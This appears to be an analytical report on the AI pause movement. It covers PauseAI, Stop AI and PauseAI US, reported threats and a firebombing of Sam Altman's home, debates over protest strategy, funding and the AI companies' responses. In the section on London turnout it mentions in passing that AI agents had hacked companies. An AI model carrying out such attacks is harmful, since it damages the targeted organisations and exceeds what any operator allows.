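OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside that day, WIRED reported. It asked them to take off their badges when they left and not to wear clothes with its logo. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of "active threat activity". The allegations remain unproven, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

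Stop AI got the most important thing right by reporting its own co-founder to the police and to the companies it was campaigning against. But it ended its statement, addressed partly to Kirchner, with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win," which was a terrible choice of slogan on a day when OpenAI's staff feared an armed attack.

PauseAI US responded by stressing that Stop AI was a separate organisation. PauseAI US volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers check the signs at its protests and reject any with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. One volunteer is assigned to keep the pavement clear. Yet PauseAI US also acknowledged that it had held a joint protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI in February 2024, when he was campaigning under the name "No AGI". The protest was legal and came before Stop AI existed, but someone outside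 the movement could easily miss the distinction.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, setting an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say that less than an hour after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the federal complaint describes him as an opponent of AI who had written about "our impending extinction". Prosecutors also allege he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

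He faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His public defender, Diamond Ward, accuses prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

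In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Ward said then that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. His diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage.

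Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both PauseAI and Stop AI. He joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemns the attack and says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

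He introduced himself on Stop AI's public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he received a firm yes and then stopped posting, several months before the attack. Elmore pointed out that the Discord server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and said her group was being "really smeared".

The moderators probably had no better option, since a question about forum rules is not a threat and police could have done little with it. But the exchange shows that nonviolence rules can remove talk of violence from a forum without changing the mind of the person who wanted to talk about it.

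### Do warnings of extinction lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of these groups, thinks they share the blame. She told Goldman that when prominent people insist extinction is imminent, some young and anxious followers will take extreme action without anyone telling them to. She does not accuse the groups of advocating violence, but she regards the lockdown at OpenAI as a warning that the movement ignored.

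Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone, including his family, could plausibly come to find the ordinary reasons for restraint weak. But two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Many people have heard the same warnings, from Nobel laureates as well as activists, and almost none have attacked anyone. One of the two men has not been found, and the other may have been psychotic. If he was, he might have fixated on some other fear had he never heard the warnings, though they could still have determined whom he targeted.

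Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, objects to grouping people who want to destroy technology by force with people who want to regulate or pause it. This is a fair defence of PauseAI's aims, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt, whose concern is the message's effect on listeners. Lubrano is more persuasive on the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century. He says they turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints, and that dismissing today's critics as technophobes could cause the same resentment.

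Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI likewise argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama don't support this argument very well. Kirchner had helped found a nonviolent group and allegedly gave up on nonviolence anyway, while Moreno-Gama came across two such groups but took part in neither's campaigns. However, people whom peaceful protest steered away from violence would not make the news, so any successes would be invisible. The Kirchner case does show that an organisation can notice when a member becomes dangerous, since Hall and his colleagues knew Kirchner well enough to be alarmed and called the police.

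Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about the mechanism, campaigners would not necessarily have to stop warning people. AI developers themselves have said that the danger is real, and if it is, the public needs to know about it. But campaigners can choose how much certainty and despair they add. A frightened listener has much more reason to write to a politician if he hears "This could kill everyone, and a treaty could prevent it" than if he hears that extinction is more than 99 per cent likely and almost here. Campaigners should also say plainly that violence would not achieve its aim, since OpenAI would carry on without Altman and governments would find it easier to dismiss everyone who shares the attacker's fears.

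### Similar names

Moderates gain from contrast only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly reverse, if a movement's opponents can convince people that the two groups are the same or closely aligned. They suggest that moderates could strengthen the contrast by openly distancing themselves from the radicals. PauseAI has done this repeatedly, but its name means nearly the same thing as Stop AI's. After the attack on Altman's home, Goldman introduced PauseAI and Stop AI to *Fortune* readers as "two anti-AI groups with similar names".

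The confusion goes further than those two. Stop AI took part in a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race" in March 2026, and PauseAI still shares a name with PauseAI US, whose leadership it no longer endorses. When a man accused of attempted murder turns out to have posted on "the PauseAI Discord", few readers will work out which organisation ran the server, or that anyone could join it. Elmore expects the problem to fade as the public learns more about AI and finds it harder to "paint [all of us] with one brush". That may happen, as it did for the climate movement, but Friends of the Earth had a distinct name and decades of work behind it before protesters climbed gantries over the M25. Until then, PauseAI is likely to share the blame for what radicals do and get little of the benefit. A new name would probably help it more than another statement condemning violence.

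## How AI safety researchers, funders and AI companies have responded

PauseAI also has to worry about its reputation in the AI safety community, which consists of the researchers, policy staff and funders who work on catastrophic risks from AI. The community's members share PauseAI's fears, and many have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. They could give PauseAI money and well-known supporters, but many doubt that street protest helps.

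### Credibility and access

Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, argued with Holly Elmore online about protests. He said that people associate them with vandalism and conspiracy theories, and that a passer-by learns only that some people are angry about something that sounds weird. He thought a flyer was more informative because it can link to the evidence and to the experts who accept it. He also said that AI companies could encourage newspapers to lump protesters in with violent extremists.

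Elmore answered that Ruthenis was projecting his own associations onto the public. She also admitted that there was no good dataset to settle the matter, because past movements differed in too many ways. A PauseAI organiser suggested that an easy way to test public reaction was to hand out flyers in a busy street while wearing a PauseAI T-shirt. In the organiser's experience, nearly everyone already dislikes AI, and a quarter to a half of people are open to the idea that it could cause extinction. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about flyers, which Ruthenis had viewed more favourably than protests.

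Another critic compared AI policy to a professional football match in which an amateur joins the team and the professionals have to spend their energy guarding against the newcomer's mistakes. A supporter of a moratorium replied that hardly any of the professionals were trying to score.

Some European politicians have engaged with PauseAI. Eight members of the European Parliament attended its Brussels conference in February 2026, and da Rui and Fournes say the German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. A prominent scientist may have more to lose by associating with it. Fournes says Yoshua Bengio deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position, but Stuart Russell gave the keynote speech at the Brussels conference. Both men signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so their disagreement is not about the danger.

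A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, thinks PauseAI is well worth funding but that its poor reputation may be the most important criticism of it. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence won far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, even though a CeSIA survey suggests that people want to slow down or pause. Fournes blames PauseAI's lack of reach and points out that the institute spent $17 million in 2024. Money probably explains most of the gap in signatures, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of famous names on PauseAI's statement, since writing to a professor is free.

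The same CeSIA member thinks outsiders can be useful. For example, PauseAI's French volunteers publicly picked apart the claims of Luc Julia, an influential AI sceptic, which would have been difficult for a research centre.

### Whether small protests grow

Elmore has said that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. One critic, who had taken part in campaigns for internet freedom and against Stuttgart 21, a German railway project, disagreed. The critic didn't remember a long run of small protests before the big ones, and thought that a movement that hasn't grown for many months probably won't start growing. Others replied that the Stuttgart protesters could draw on a long history of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. They said that Germany's environmental movement also helped bring out large crowds after the Fukushima nuclear accident, while countries without such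 a movement saw almost no protests.

Attendance at protests in London has grown. Only Joseph Miller and one other person attended PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023. Turnout rose to a few dozen in the summer of 2025 and about 300 in February 2026. Around 1,000 people attended a rally on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). By contrast, attendance at Elmore's protests in San Francisco had stayed between 25 and 40 when she gave figures.

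Much of the growth in London followed events that PauseAI had no part in. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and protesters took his warning to Downing Street (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). AI agents that had hacked companies were also in the news. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days. The critic was therefore right that publicity matters more than a run of small protests. But those people had a group to join because Miller and a few others had kept a tiny one going for three years, which is roughly the purpose da Rui and Fournes gave for such a group.

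Signing up is easy, and far fewer people marched two months later. An earlier post, *One year of PauseAI UK*, counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month and perhaps 100 who would turn up fairly reliably. It estimated a roughly 20 per cent chance that the group would reach 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world, given its funding and staff at the time.

### Capture by other interests

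Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who supports advocacy for stopping AGI research, passed on an objection from a private group chat: a mass movement creates political will that more skilled operators may take over. AI companies could then end up more entrenched, or America could stop and leave China alone in the lead. The example given in the chat was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator that fell under hostile control. Someone in the chat seems to have preferred private diplomacy, which outsiders would find harder to hijack.

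The example doesn't quite fit, because it concerns the capture of a regulator, which could happen just as easily to a regulator that officials had agreed on in private. Da Rui and Fournes add that a precise demand is hard to twist, since anyone can see whether a proposed law would pause frontier AI. They also require national groups to sign a charter and to use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. These rules may keep new groups in line, but they have not resolved the confusion with PauseAI US.

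A movement could also turn against AI in general without anybody taking it over. The maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. In response, the group keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. CeSIA's commenter makes the better argument that a public movement on AI will form anyway, perhaps around jobs or copyright. This year's ballot measures against data centres suggest that it already has. If so, researchers who stay away from PauseAI will not prevent a mass movement, and they will be left with one that cares less about extinction.

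### The London march of 28 February 2026

A related worry is that coalition partners with other concerns will crowd out the extinction message. PauseAI UK took that risk when it marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harms AI is already doing. Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, launched Pull the Plug in late 2025. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI.

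PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers in its press release. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and cites Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. The figures are compatible because people come and go during a march.

The organisers shared one demand, that the chief executives of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and list of demands so that supporters could tell the two groups apart. Its press release quoted Russell's claim that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 per cent if companies build superintelligence.

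The speeches were less clear about extinction. One attendee, who approved of the coalition and was thinking of donating, complained that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning it. Transformer's reporter wrote that PauseAI's leadership team did speak of existential risk. Both could be right, since PauseAI had more than one speaker. Irina Tavera, its organising director, talked about autonomous weapons in an early speech. Outside Google DeepMind, Fournes listed the crowd's concerns as "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity" and said they all led to the same conclusion, to slow down. Someone who heard only those passages could reasonably think that PauseAI was playing down extinction.

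The attendee also disputes Da Rui and Fournes's claim that, at the assembly, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". According to the attendee, nobody converged. People sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and extinction made several of the lists because some of those present already believed in that risk. The attendee adds that before the march began, the organisers had already agreed to demand a pause. PauseAI wrote in its own press release that people marched in order to demand a pause, which supports that last point. The march shows that people with different fears will join a march for the same demand, but it is poor evidence that they persuade one another.

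By the autumn, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug were marching separately. PauseAI UK called its November rally the March Against AI Extinction. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction.

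A broad coalition can still warn about human extinction. The American campaign Irreplaceable brought together nurses, climate activists and the Women's March for a walkout on 20 October. The campaign's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes the warning that "AI could kill all humans".

### Who pays for the campaigns

The groups have very different budgets:

- **PauseAI** says it has operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, or about $200,000 a year.
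- **PauseAI UK** costs around £100,000 a year, according to Miller. PauseAI covered this until the middle of 2026, when it began asking national groups to raise their own money.
- **PauseAI US** projected a budget of $440,000 for one year, with a staff of three, according to a fundraising appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*.
- **ControlAI** has a budget about ten times PauseAI's, according to Fournes. If he was comparing it with PauseAI's average spending, that would be roughly $2 million a year.

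In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI's money would run out in October. The organisation needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Its plans included a fundraiser so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing". PauseAI UK was also down to about three months of funds by mid-year. The November rally suggests that the British group found some money, but it doesn't show whether the international organisation did, because the two now raise funds separately.

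PauseAI announced in 2025 that it had received money from the Future of Life Institute, and advertised four paid jobs at the same time. Goldman names the institute as PauseAI's largest single funder. The institute also supports Elmore. Its *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, nearly half of her organisation's projected budget. Both groups therefore depend heavily on the same funder, which would have unusual influence if it wanted them to settle their differences.

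The biggest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, according to The Next Web. It advises wealthy donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants, said in late 2024 that it declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, often because another funder would suit them better or its staff had other priorities that quarter. He said it had mostly funded training people and basic research, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions", because it was very unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them.

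This policy is enough to explain why Coefficient Giving might not fund a campaign for a pause, since such a campaign advocates a specific intervention. Critics suspect other motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the organisation avoids anyone who might say something controversial and embarrass Moskovitz. Another critic says its staff tried to hold back people who wanted to explain the danger bluntly to politicians, apparently because the staff thought them too inexperienced.

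Habryka called his account speculative, and he has a stake in it because his own organisation could no longer get funding. Muehlhauser confirmed one part, that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy work, though he said the boundaries were much looser than Habryka had claimed. Politics therefore affects some grants, but neither critic was writing about PauseAI, and the idea that fear of embarrassment has cost PauseAI money is a guess.

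Smaller donors have given their reasons more directly. One thinks PauseAI's strategy is close to the best available but has not donated, because PauseAI does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build frontier AI. The donor guesses that a treaty is three times as likely to succeed if it starts with American politicians as with Australian ones. Volunteers in Australia reply that their country has influence with both countries, and that a proposal from a neutral state would not look like either side surrendering. Another potential donor, Dave Kasten, will not give to PauseAI while it shares a name with Elmore's group.

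Vael Gates, who founded a grassroots group, argued in November that such groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety (Gates (2026), *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*). More money is coming, but much of it will be from people who grew rich at Anthropic, whose co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A group that demonstrates outside Anthropic's offices would find that money awkward to accept, and might not be offered it. One donor was considering giving to PauseAI US because Anthropic's staff were unlikely to give it much.

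### What the companies have said and done

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. PauseAI held its first protest the same month, with only a handful of people, so protest is very unlikely to have prompted them to sign.

AI companies' later remarks about a pause are harder to trace. PauseAI's press release for the London march says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause in principle, and the marchers asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic said that everyone would benefit if there were a way "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". This is a notable statement from a leading AI company, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to using such an option. In November, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's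 headquarters during its stock market debut to demand a ban on AI that improves itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026).

Da Rui and Fournes cite Anthropic's sentence as a sign that opinion is shifting, but do not claim that PauseAI caused it. CeSIA's commenter thought the influence ran the other way, because recent announcements by all three companies had made it easy for other people to support a pause. The September surge fits that view, since a warning from an Anthropic researcher helped start it. Protest may still have influenced the companies indirectly, for instance by troubling employees who then pressed their managers, but showing that would require testimony from inside the companies.

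The best case for campaigners' influence is PauseAI UK's 2025 open letter to Hassabis. *TIME* covered the letter at length, and da Rui and Fournes say its article was the first to reveal that Google DeepMind had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, the company gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

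The company may have planned to do so anyway, and PauseAI has an interest in suggesting otherwise. But the timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the company. The letter also had advantages over a march, because it accused one company of breaking a specific promise, 60 policymakers signed it, and a journalist could check the facts. Letting a government institute test a model early is also a much smaller concession than stopping work on the next one.
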